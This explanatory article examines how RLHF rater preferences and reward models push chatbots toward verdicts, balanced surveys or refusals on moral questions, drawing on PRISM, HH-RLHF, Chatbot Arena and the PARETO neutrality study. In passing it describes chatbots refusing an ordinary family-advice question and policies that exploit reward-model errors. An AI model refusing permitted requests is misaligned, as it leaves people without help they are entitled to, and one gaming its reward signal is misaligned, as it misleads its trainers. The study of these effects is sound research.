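# Rater Preferences for Hedged Versus Direct Answers on Moral Questions

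## Kinds of answer to a moral question, and how a rating becomes a habit

When people ask chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude moral questions, the chatbots may give a plain judgement, a balanced overview or a polite refusal. Ratings partly determine which of these a chatbot tends to give. During training, developers show two candidate answers to a rater, who may be a person or another language model (an AI rater). They record which answer the rater prefers and adjust the chatbot so that similar answers become more likely. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; latest version September 2026) describes it as one stage among several. Before it, developers train the model to imitate example answers, and many now add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. Ratings are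 therefore not the only influence on a chatbot's manner, but according to Lambert, it learns style and other hard-to-quantify preferences mostly through them.

Raters can check some answers against the facts, but they may disagree about what a good answer to a moral question looks like. Some want the chatbot to say what is right, while others want it to set out the positions and leave the choice to the person asking. Raters in existing datasets tend to mark down both opinions and refusals to give one.

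Some moral questions are personal dilemmas, such as "Is it wrong to tell my mother, who has dementia, that her dead husband is at work?" The person asking probably has to tell their mother something today. Others concern contested policies on which informed people vote in opposite ways, such as "Should abortion be legal?" Still others are settled, such as "Was slavery wrong?"

### Four ways to answer

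A chatbot could answer the dementia question in any of these ways:

| Kind of answer | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines to take up the substance | "I can't advise on a family matter like this one. Her doctor or a dementia helpline would be a better place to ask." |
| Survey | Sets out several positions with their reasons and endorses none | "Some people hold that a person with dementia is owed the truth like anyone else, and that small lies wear away trust. Others hold that if she cannot retain the news, telling her only makes her grieve again. Many carers look for a way round, such as asking her to talk about him." |
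| Qualified verdict | Says what is right or wrong here, and gives the main opposing reason or says what would change the answer | "No, it isn't wrong if the truth would only make her lose him again every afternoon. The cost is that you are deciding for her what she may know. If she has a clear spell and asks whether he is dead, tell her." |
| Flat verdict | Says what is right or wrong here and stops | "No, it isn't wrong. You are sparing her a grief she can't hold on to." |

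The survey and the qualified verdict draw on much the same reasons, but the qualified verdict also includes a conclusion, so the woman knows what the speaker thinks she should do.

Any of these answers can also contain a disclaimer or a hedge. A disclaimer is a stock sentence about the speaker's limits or the topic's sensitivity, such as "As an AI, I have no opinions". It can even come before a verdict that contradicts it. A hedge is any wording that weakens commitment to a claim, such as "probably", "in most cases" or "some would disagree".

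Refusals and hedges are different behaviours. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a taxonomy of refusals, found no hedging in the coded refusals of 16 models. Automatic counting can also mistake an answer in an unexpected form for a refusal. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), which put moral dilemmas to a panel of models, 121 replies from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were flagged as refusals. In 118 of them, the model engaged with the dilemma and declined only to rate it on a numeric scale. Two items about assisted suicide accounted for 81 of these.

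A survey is a reasonable reply to the abortion question, but in reply to the slavery question it would be both-sidesing. Both-sidesing means giving a survey where the question does not warrant one, or giving one that avoids what the person asked. *Hedging and Non-Affirmation* (Javed, Yanni and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar real case. The study asked seven models whether members of 205 national and ethnic groups should have rights that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights grants to everyone. When asked whether one group should have the right to return to its country, a model said yes and cited the relevant law. When asked the same question about another group, the same model called the matter complex and gave arguments for and against, including national security as an argument against.

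None of the seven models hedged on prompts about freedom from slavery, and they hedged most on prompts about taking part in elections. These were 2025 models, and a question about a present right is slightly different from the historical question about slavery, but the result suggests that the models did not hedge on every prompt that contained a moral word.

### Four reasons to hedge

Suppose an answer to the dementia question ends with "It really depends, and there may be no single right answer here." At least four situations could lead to that sentence.

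The speaker may lack facts, such as whether the mother forgets within minutes, whether she grieves afresh each time she hears the news, or whether she once asked her daughter always to tell her the truth. Someone who hedges for this reason would stop once the daughter supplied these facts.

The speaker may instead have all the facts and still be morally uncertain, unable to decide how to weigh honesty against sparing someone pain. More detail about the mother would not help them decide, but a good argument might.

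Disagreement among reasonable people is also different, because it concerns other people's views. A speaker can be quite sure that the lie is kind and still think it fair to mention that thoughtful carers disagree about it. On abortion, such disagreement is the most obvious reason for caution.

Finally, a role can call for reticence. A civil servant may have a firm opinion on abortion but believe it would be wrong to share it when a member of the public asks at work. A company may want the same restraint from a chatbot that talks to people of every political party. New facts or arguments wouldn't change the answer in these cases, because the speaker isn't in doubt.

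None of the four reasons gives much justification for hedging on whether slavery is wrong. No missing fact would change the verdict, no serious moral doubt remains, reasonable people do not disagree, and it is hard to think of a role that a plain "yes" would compromise.

These reasons call for different answers. If facts are missing, the best reply may be a question, or a verdict with conditions attached. If the speaker is holding back because of a role, conditions are irrelevant. Javed and colleagues accept that hedging may suit questions with several justifiable views and questions whose answer is uncertain. But "uncertain" could mean either missing facts or moral doubt, and a rater looking at "it really depends" can't tell which.

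Measures of hedging do not separate the reasons for it either. *Jagged Judges* (2026) uses a five-point scale, from a clear, direct argument at 1 to an answer whose position is hard to make out at 5. Opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty and caveats all raise the score. On this scale the survey in the table would probably score near 5 and the qualified verdict 2 or 3, whatever the reasons behind them. Javed and colleagues count a response as hedging when it refers to an opposing view, even one it plays down, unless it mentions that view only to refute it. "I'm honestly not sure" therefore counts as hedging in *Jagged Judges* but does not, by itself, count for Javed and colleagues. Because the definitions differ, the rate of hedging in one study is a poor guide to the rate in another.

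Sometimes the wording of an answer shows why it hedges. "If she forgets within minutes, then no" clearly depends on a fact. Otherwise, a rater can test the hedge by supplying the facts in a follow-up question and seeing whether the model drops it. Raters usually have to judge the answer before they can do this. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers talked to the model and, at each turn, picked one of two possible responses to continue with. They could question the model about its reasons only after making that choice.

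So two raters can prefer the same hedged answer for different reasons. One thinks the daughter left out something important, and the other thinks chatbots shouldn't give moral opinions. If the daughter had described her mother's condition fully, the first rater would probably have preferred a direct answer and the second would not.

A language model may also produce the sentence only because similar sentences earned high scores in training, and not for any of the four reasons. This possibility has no good counterpart in a thoughtful human speaker. How it can happen depends on what developers do with the ratings.

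### Who supplies the label

The process starts with preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two answers, and a label recording which answer the rater preferred. The crowdworkers in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* were told to choose the more helpful and honest response and reminded that lying isn't helpful. Those instructions don't specify whether a survey or a verdict helps the daughter more, so each rater has to decide alone.

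The label can also leave out how strongly a rater preferred one answer. Lambert describes early projects in which raters marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale with no midpoint, and developers then reduced the mark to a binary signal for training. A rater who leaned slightly towards the survey and one who found the verdict offensive would produce the same training label. The developers of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, instead proposed a training rule with a margin that depends on how far apart the two answers were in the ratings.

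AI raters can replace human raters at this step. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) kept human labels for helpfulness but used a model's labels for harmlessness. A separate language model, called the feedback model, was given the prompt, both responses and a written principle to judge by, and chose a response in a multiple-choice format. A crowdworker's general instructions may not contain such a principle. The rest of the training was the same as with human labels.

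Much of the appeal of AI raters is their low price. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a single preference label costs about a dollar or more from a human and less than a cent from a frontier model. As a rule of thumb, he says, human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. This matters for moral questions because an AI rater that favors answers surveying several views would skew the whole dataset toward such answers. Lambert reports that leading laboratories still regard human labels as a competitive advantage.

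Besides labelling preference pairs, AI raters are used to test finished models and, more recently, to score answers during training against a rubric, a list of criteria for the particular prompt. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) distinguished three ways to set up such a judge: comparing two answers, grading a single answer, or grading an answer with a reference solution provided. A reference solution helps with a mathematics problem, but for a question about abortion, somebody would first have to decide what the reference should be.

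The same study found that a judge's choice could depend on which answer came first. When the researchers swapped the order of two answers, GPT-4 gave consistent results in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. Those are old models, and the answers were deliberately hard to tell apart. Zheng and colleagues' precaution is still sensible. They asked the judge twice, with the order reversed the second time, and counted a win only if the same answer won both times.

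### From a score to a habit

A chatbot in training produces answers that no rater has seen, so developers train a reward model to score them. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer, and it returns a single number for any prompt and answer.

To connect such numbers to the labels, the standard method uses the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A-r_B))}$$

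Here $A$ and $B$ are two answers to the same prompt, $P(A \text{ over } B)$ is the probability that a rater prefers $A$, and $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the reward model's scores for $A$ and $B$. $\exp$ raises $e$, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets.

Suppose the qualified verdict on the dementia question has a score of 2 and the survey a score of 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives $1/(1+\exp(-1))$, or about 0.73. The reward model predicts that a rater will pick the qualified verdict about 73 times in 100. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because only the difference counts. Equal scores would give 50 in 100.

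Training works backward from the known labels to the scores. Developers adjust the reward model to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible. For each pair, they try to reduce the loss $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose the qualified verdict and 1.31 if the rater chose the survey. Labels to which the model gave a low probability change the scores more than labels to which it gave a high one.

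Lambert explains that the formula assumes every answer has an underlying strength and that people's choices are a noisy reflection of it. This is an approximation even for ordinary questions. The formula gives each answer one score, the same for every rater, and the score does not record why anyone preferred it.

The developers then train the chatbot itself towards higher scores. They do not let it chase them without limit. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the usual objective as

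$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

In this expression, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the chatbot's answer, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for that answer. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and answers. The chatbot in training is $\pi$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, stays fixed. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the chatbot now differs from the starting model. It is the average of $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over the answers that the chatbot now gives. The number $\beta$, which is greater than zero, is the weight of the penalty for this difference. An answer that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start contributes about 2.3 to the average, for a penalty of $2.3\beta$.

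The penalty is used because the reward model only approximates raters' judgments, and it is reliable only for answers that resemble those it was trained on. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that without a penalty, training can collapse onto a narrow set of high-scoring answers that exploit the reward model's errors. Lambert reports that most RLHF systems still used such a penalty as of 2026.

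The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}$$

The best possible chatbot by this standard, $\pi^*$, gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$. Dividing by $Z(x)$, the sum of those products over all possible answers, makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranged, the objective is a constant minus $\beta$ times the divergence between $\pi$ and the distribution described above. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when $\pi$ equals that distribution.

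In a simplified version of the dementia question, the starting model gives the survey 80% of the time and the qualified verdict 20%, and their scores are still 1 and 2. With $\beta = 10$, the penalty for drifting from the starting model is large, and the verdict rises only to about 22%. With $\beta = 1$ it rises to about 40%. With $\beta = 0.25$ it reaches 93%, although the reward model still predicts that raters would choose the survey more than a quarter of the time. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the chatbot gives the highest-scoring answer practically every time. A moderate lean among raters can therefore turn into near-uniform behaviour, to a degree that depends on $\beta$, a setting that has nothing to do with ethics.

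The result also depends on the starting model. An answer that the model would never give has a probability of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by any reward. If the model already produces a stock disclaimer often, a small advantage in score is enough to make it routine. Actual training only approximates the exact solution. Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers can also train the chatbot directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model, but that method has the same objective, so the same arithmetic applies.

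Ratings can also affect answers to questions that raters never saw. A single reward model scores the answers to every prompt, so a label that changes its score for one answer can also change its scores for similar wording elsewhere. If raters reward "reasonable people disagree" in answers about abortion, the model may also score the phrase slightly higher in answers about slavery, unless the data also contain pairs in which raters marked it down.

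## What raters reward and penalise in existing preference datasets

Several large preference datasets are public, so researchers can study which kinds of answer raters prefer. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) analysed seven datasets with a single method. In the dataset richest in contentious topics, raters tended to reject answers that asserted a firm opinion, and they rejected answers that declined to give one even more often.

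### From pairs of answers to a win rate

Earlier studies mostly chose a feature in advance, such as length or politeness, and measured whether raters liked it. Movva and colleagues wanted to find features nobody had thought of, so they began with the answers alone. They first removed non-English prompts and questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics. An embedding model then turned each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings had similar lists. Subtracting one list from the other captures how two answers to the same prompt differ, but people can't interpret the resulting numbers.

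To make the difference between two answers readable, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that rebuilds the difference from a few features. It had 32 features for each dataset and used about four for any one pair. A feature is positive if the first answer has more of it and negative if the second does. A language model wrote a short description of each feature based on five pairs in which it was strong. Another model applied that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers kept the feature only if this model's values correlated reliably with the autoencoder's.

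The features found in this way are a dataset's measurable preferences. Raters' labels can carry information only about features that differ between paired answers. If both answers to every abortion prompt summarised the range of views, researchers could not tell from the labels whether raters would have preferred a verdict.

Expressed preferences are the features that also predict which answer the raters chose. For each feature separately, the researchers fitted this regression:

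$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)$$

Here $z$ is the value of the feature, $\ell$ is the difference in word count between the two answers, $\alpha$ is a baseline constant, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+\exp(-t))$ is the function that the Bradley-Terry formula applies to a difference in scores. A positive $\beta$ means that answers with more of the feature tend to win. Raters often like longer answers, so without the length term, $\beta$ would include some of the effect of length for any feature that is common in long answers.

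The researchers then converted $\beta$ into a change in win rate, which is the average difference in the predicted chance of winning between an answer that has more of the feature than its competitor and one that has less, with the difference in length held fixed. If the two answers are otherwise evenly matched, a change of −8 points means winning about 46 comparisons in 100 instead of 54. Most of the effects below are therefore modest, and the disfavoured answer still wins often. Movva and colleagues point out that the features may not be what caused the raters' choices. A reward model can still learn the correlation.

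### Opinions and refusals in PRISM

PRISM is the most useful of the seven datasets for moral questions because its collectors encouraged participants to raise contentious topics such as abortion and religion. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes how participants filled in a survey about themselves and what they wanted from a chatbot, then wrote their own prompts in live conversations and rated the responses. *PRISM-X* (2026), which reuses the data, reports 1,500 participants from 75 countries. The 21 models that produced the answers dated from 2023. After the opening exchange, the highest-rated model stayed for the rest of the conversation, so in later turns participants compared two answers from a model they already liked.

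The table gives the features that bear most directly on verdicts, surveys and refusals, with four other datasets for comparison.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Informative answer of several sentences, rather than a refusal or brief acknowledgement | +44 | 23% |
| PRISM | Substantive information in reply to an abortion prompt | +11 | 4% |
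| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone without partisan language | +9 | 10% |
| PRISM | Avoids moral and political judgements and controversial topics | +8 | 12% |
| PRISM | Does not present both sides' arguments | 0 | 12% |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 | 22% |
| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 | 12% |
| PRISM | Won't express personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
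| HH-RLHF | Uncertain or deflecting, rather than direct and specific | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Avoids expressing emotions or moral judgements | −5 | 11% |
| Chatbot Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 22% |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Reddit | Definitive, unqualified answer | +8 | 12% |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on individual preferences and circumstances | +1 | 12% |

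In PRISM, 13 of the 23 features with reliable descriptions predicted the raters' choices after a correction for multiple testing, so the entries near zero deserve little weight. The numbers also make raters' distinctions between answers look sharper than they were, because where participants had ranked four answers, Movva and colleagues compared only the top one with the bottom one. If answers that surveyed different views regularly came second, the win rates would not show it.

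### Three explanations of the PRISM result

Movva and colleagues conclude that PRISM raters want the model to engage with a contentious question, but with "the right amount of balance". If so, raters prefer an informative survey of views to either an opinion or a refusal. The same results could also come from two groups of raters with opposite preferences, or from the quality of the answers that were compared with the opinion or refusal.

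The gains for a neutral tone and for substantive information on abortion are consistent with a preference for surveys, as is the 9-point gain for neutral, on-topic discussion of religion. But if raters wanted surveys as such, they should have penalised answers that left out one side's arguments, and they did not. The largest effect in the dataset, +44, is for giving an informative answer at all, which could equally be a survey or a qualified verdict. The loss for "definitive opinions" is also hard to interpret, because it isn't clear whether a qualified verdict counts as definitive. The one on the dementia question, for example, says "No, it isn't wrong" and then gives a drawback and a condition. PRISM therefore provides good evidence that raters like information in a calm tone, but much weaker evidence that they want the speaker to withhold a conclusion.

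The regression has no term for who did the rating, so it can't distinguish a preference shared by all raters from a split between two camps. If a neutral answer beats an opinionated one in 54 comparisons out of 100, every rater might choose the neutral answer 54% of the time, or 54% of raters might always choose it and the rest never. The regression gives −8 for the opinion in both cases.

Two camps of raters alone would still have trouble producing the whole pattern, in which opinions and refusals to give one both lose on average. If every pair compared an opinion with a refusal, each loss for one would be a win for the other, so they could not both lose on average. Either a third kind of answer beat both, or the two losses came from different prompts and different people. The latter is quite possible in PRISM, where participants picked their own topics. People who want a chatbot's opinion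 probably ask for it more often, so they get more refusals.

Researchers need many ratings from each person to detect groups with opposing preferences. Community Alignment has enough, and Movva and colleagues used it to let each rater have a separate $\beta$ and estimate the average and spread. For answers in paragraphs instead of bullet points, the average was −0.37 and the standard deviation 0.42. Raters as a whole clearly preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. A pooled result near zero, such as the +1 for "it depends on the individual", can hide a larger minority, because raters who differ at all around an average of zero split about evenly in which way they lean. Disagreement about that feature is probably mild, since it was not among the five on which raters differed most. Movva and colleagues did not run the same analysis on PRISM.

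The remaining explanation is that an answer that withheld an opinion may have lost simply because its competitor said something useful. Every feature describes a difference between two answers, so one answer's loss always depends on what the other contained. PRISM's 21 models answered independently, and on a topic like abortion some gave concrete information while others declined to answer. The regression also didn't control for other features of the same answer, apart from its length. When a reply that mentions being an AI, declines to give an opinion and supplies no information loses, it adds to the apparent penalty for all three. A survey of views also withholds an opinion, and PRISM's −14 doesn't separate a full survey from an empty refusal.

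Two other PRISM features also suggest that raters have no general taste for neutrality. Their descriptions are almost identical, yet "avoids personal opinions; uses a neutral, informational tone" loses 8 points and "neutral, impersonal tone; avoids first-person opinions" gains 5. The two features may have appeared in pairs with different competing answers. They may also be less alike than their descriptions suggest, because the average correlation between descriptions and features across the seven datasets was only 0.33.

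Such a number can easily mislead. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability lost 34 points, although 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. One user had asked for elegant outfits for a formal event and got advice to rent or buy second-hand. The raters may have had nothing against sustainability. Similarly, a PRISM participant who asked for facts about abortion may have marked down an opinion because it didn't answer the question.

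The pooled regression shows that an informative answer matters more than a balanced one, because the description of the +44 feature includes what the competing answer lacked. It cannot distinguish a mild preference that everyone shares from a strong one that divides people, or show whether opinions lost to surveys of different views or to qualified verdicts. It also averages over topics. The researchers embedded the answers but not the prompts, so a rater who wanted a verdict on lying to a parent and a survey of views on abortion would appear to have no clear preference. A direct test would have the same raters compare a verdict, a survey and a refusal of similar length, in every pairing, on several kinds of moral question.

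### The same answer in front of different raters

HH-RLHF contains the crowdworkers' comparisons from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*. In this dataset, uncertain or deflecting answers lost 14 points. Direct advice gained 7 points over a clarifying question, although a question may be the best reply when a moral problem depends on a missing fact. Answers that avoided emotions and moral judgements lost 5 points in HH-RLHF, while those that avoided moral and political judgements gained 8 in PRISM. The prompts may explain the difference. HH-RLHF includes many requests for help with something violent or illegal, where a moral judgement may amount to telling the user not to do it. PRISM participants more often asked about public controversies.

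On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for one of two answers, refusals lost 31 points, the strongest effect in that dataset. Movva and colleagues found that the pairs with the strongest values mostly contained a correct refusal of a toxic request and a competitor that complied, so the figure is weak evidence of how raters would judge a refusal to a daughter who asks whether she may lie to her mother. The loss of 21 points for cautious framing is more relevant, because it covers disclaimers, hypotheticals and attributing views to third parties, as a survey of opinions does when it opens with "Some people hold". Answers that said outright that they came from an AI without personal experiences or opinions lost only 3 points.

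The Reddit data come from people writing to each other, not to a chatbot. The preferred comment in each pair had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the other. The votes show what readers preferred, which may differ from what the person asking wanted. Readers favoured definitive, unqualified answers by 8 points, the same margin by which definitive opinions lost in PRISM.

Community Alignment gave its raters the same instructions as PRISM, but a single model wrote all the candidate answers and was prompted to make the values in them diverse. The answers differed mainly in content and varied little in whether they engaged with the prompt, so a penalty for refusing could hardly have appeared, whatever the raters thought of refusals. The data did show a gain of 36 points for concrete, practical suggestions that do not recast the request as an ethical or philosophical matter.

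Each dataset had its own features, so some of these contrasts could come from differences in the descriptions. To check, Movva and colleagues had a language model apply the same list of descriptions to 10,000 pairs from each dataset. Several preferences still reversed between datasets. For example, raters rewarded flippant jokes on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but penalised them in HH-RLHF.

### Mixed datasets and changed labels

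Developers often combine such datasets to train one reward model. Suppose a mixture has equal numbers of pairs of otherwise evenly matched answers from PRISM, where the definitive answer wins 46% of the time, and from Reddit, where it wins 54%. The pooled win rate is 50%, so training would not push the reward model's scores for definitive answers up or down. With three Reddit pairs for every PRISM pair, the rate rises to 52% and definitive answers score slightly higher. The balance between definitive answers and surveys of views would then depend on how many pairs came from each source.

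That calculation assumes the reward model treats all prompts alike. But the model also takes the prompt as input, so it could learn to reward bluntness for prompts that look like Reddit posts and neutrality for prompts that look like political questions. A question about a mother with dementia resembles both kinds of prompt. Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences in a mixture may cancel out or affect the model in unexpected ways, because standard RLHF does not represent disagreement between raters.

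They also tested the effect of changing the labels. In Chatbot Arena, they found the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, reversed up to 1,000 of the labels so that the refusal won, and trained a small reward model on the result. With the original labels, the model's accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, was 8.9%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. After 1,000 reversals it was 46.2%. Accuracy on mathematics, instruction following and the other skills changed by no more than the margin of error. The dataset drew on releases of roughly 100,000 and 140,000 comparisons, so they changed only a small fraction of the labels.

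The experiment shows that a reward model's scores for refusals can depend on relatively few labels, and that developers can find those labels. Repeating it for moral opinions would be harder. Most people would agree that a vote for toxic content is a bad training signal, but a rater who prefers a survey of views on abortion to a verdict hasn't made a comparable mistake. Before reversing that label, developers would have to decide that the verdict was the better answer.

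### Reward models and hedged facts

Earlier research looked at hedging in factual answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score answers to questions about capital cities. The answers differed only in how confident they sounded. Plain statements such as "It's Nouakchott" scored 4.03 on average, compared with 0.82 for statements with a strengthener, such as "I'm 100% certain", and −1.86 for statements with a weakener, such as "I'm not sure, maybe".

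By the Bradley-Terry formula, the score gap of 5.89 between plain and weakened statements means that raters should choose the plain one about 997 times in 1,000. Yet the labels in the model's training data disfavoured hedging only slightly. Zhou and colleagues found weakeners in 4.47% of the texts that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. The training data covered other tasks besides capital cities, so the two measurements aren't strictly comparable, but a slight preference in the labels can evidently accompany a very large gap in scores.

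Only not knowing the answer justifies a hedge about the capital of Mauritania, and anyone can look that up. A hedge on a moral question may instead come from moral doubt or the speaker's role. The finding about factual answers is therefore no evidence that raters want moral verdicts. PRISM raters disliked both definitive opinions and uncertainty that took the place of an answer. However, a reward model that has learned to penalise phrases such as "I'm not sure" in factual answers may also penalise them in moral answers, even when the doubt is sincere.

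Later reward models still penalise hedging. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the OpenAssistant model, on questions with known answers. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer and counted how often each model still scored it above an unhedged wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 22.6 points on average. The OpenAssistant model, the oldest of the five, lost 9.4 points, and the newer ones lost between 22.6 and 30.6. They removed most of the penalty by finding the direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to hedging and subtracting it. They used the known correct answers to check whether this worked, which isn't possible for disputed moral questions.

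In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to 100 questions about language-processing research, replacing a few specific claims with many broad ones. People and four reward models compared the two versions. The reward models favoured the vague version far more often than people did, and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements are harder to prove wrong, so raters may have penalised them less in the training data.

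The two results are compatible, because a vague answer need not express doubt. One of their examples, that exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being", is confident but nearly empty. Neither study reports separate results for moral questions. But an answer to the dementia question can touch on honesty, grief and trust in the same assured tone, and a reward model with both biases might well score it above a reply that says "I honestly don't know, but I think I would tell her."

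## When people on opposite sides approve of the same balanced answer

Raters can disagree about a moral question without disagreeing about what makes a good answer to it, and vice versa. A supporter and an opponent of legal abortion may both approve of an answer that states their cases fairly. Two friends who both think it is acceptable for a daughter to lie to her mother may still disagree about whether a chatbot should tell her so.

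Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, measured disagreement about the moral question alone. Three annotators independently labeled 100 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions. They chose which action to follow, first from the description alone and then after reading a negative consequence of each action. They also marked which action was better for the person described, regardless of what was right overall.

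To compare these choices, Shafiei and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is how often two annotators agree, and $P_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Two annotators agreed on the right action 66% of the time on average. Chance would give about 50%, so kappa was 0.32. Kappa rose to 0.36 after the annotators read the consequences. Two annotators agreed on who benefits 96% of the time, for a kappa of 0.92.

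These figures imply that all three annotators chose the same action in only 49 of the 100 dilemmas, or 52 once they knew the consequences. If they had chosen between two actions at random, all three would have agreed in about 25. They all agreed on who benefits in 94, so they evidently understood the situations in much the same way and still disagreed about what to do. Reading the consequences made little difference, which suggests that they weighed the same considerations differently. However, they read only one drawback per action, which is less than a person would want to know, and three annotators is a very small panel.

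The annotators never judged a chatbot's answer, so their labels don't show whether they would have preferred a verdict or a survey of views. Finding out requires both people's own positions on a set of questions and their ratings of answers to those questions.

### Twenty issues and four kinds of answer

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents PARETO, a dataset of ratings from 7,434 American participants on 20 contested policy issues, including abortion, gun control and the death penalty. For each issue, the researchers used one question, such as "Should abortion be legal?", to establish which side a participant was on. They also took ten questions per issue from Reddit and lightly edited them. Some were neutral, and others leaned towards one side or argued openly for it.

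Each of the 200 Reddit questions received eight answers, which makes 1,600 in total. The answers took four stances:

- **Default:** five models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick) answered with little instruction beyond a length of 150 words.
- **For:** GPT-5.4 argued for the policy. Its instructions were to state the arguments as facts and leave out disclaimers about having no opinions.
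- **Against:** GPT-5.4 argued against the policy under the same instructions.
- **Balanced:** GPT-5.4 condensed the two one-sided answers into paragraphs of equal length, between a short opening and a closing on the trade-offs. It was not to take a side. The supporters' case came first for half of the questions and second for the other half.

The balanced answer is a survey. The one-sided answers are close to flat verdicts, except that they come with supporting arguments.

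Participants first gave their own position on an issue. They then read one randomly chosen answer, without knowing which model had written it, and rated their agreement with seven statements on a five-point scale. Each participant did this for four issues, which produced 208,152 ratings. The main results use the statement "I approve of this AI response", with "strongly disagree" counted as 0, "neither" as 0.5 and "strongly agree" as 1. A score of 0.68 means that the average rating fell between "neither" and "agree", not that 68% of people approved.

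### Maximum equal approval

Stray and colleagues use these scores to define a politically neutral answer. It should please both sides as much as possible and please them equally. They call this maximum equal approval:

$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}} |s_1(y) - s_2(y)|$$

In this formula, $y$ is an answer, and $s_1(y)$ and $s_2(y)$ are its average approval scores from the two sides. The set $\mathcal{P}$ is the Pareto frontier, which excludes an answer if another scores higher with one side and at least as high with the other. The answer in $\mathcal{P}$ with the smallest gap between its two scores is $y^*$.

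Without the frontier, an answer that everybody hated would count as perfectly neutral. A curt refusal might come close to that.

Stray (2025) had proposed the idea a year earlier in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, partly as a formal version of Wikipedia's neutrality policy. Wikipedia's editors aim for a text in which all the major participants in a dispute can recognise their own views, even though they still disagree. Stray considered training a chatbot to have no effect on anyone's opinions but rejected the idea because the chatbot would have to hide good arguments that might change someone's mind.

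One objection is that approval is different from truth. Stray and colleagues reply that people will mark down an answer that uses misleading arguments against their side, so the standard should push models towards accuracy, but they leave this to future work. Another objection is that treating a powerful group and a weak one alike preserves the difference in power. They reply that the standard helps smaller groups, since their approval counts as much as the majority's, and that people often dispute which side holds the power.

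To apply the definition, somebody must also decide which positions count as sides. Stray would include positions that many people hold and leave out those that are merely conceivable. The sides are easy to identify on abortion, but on whether slavery was wrong, somebody must first decide whether the answer should present the views of slavery's defenders.

### What each side approved of

The table gives average approval scores across the 20 issues. "Conservative" and "liberal" refer to a participant's position on each issue, because many participants were on the conservative side of one issue and the liberal side of another.

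| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Share of issues on which it achieved maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| One-sided, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
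| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |

On these averages, the two sides' approval differs by 0.01 for Grok's default answers, the same as for the balanced ones. But both sides liked the balanced answers more, so Grok's are off the frontier. Claude's are on it because liberals rated them slightly higher than the balanced answers, 0.70 to 0.69. The researchers made this comparison for each issue, and the balanced answer had the maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20.

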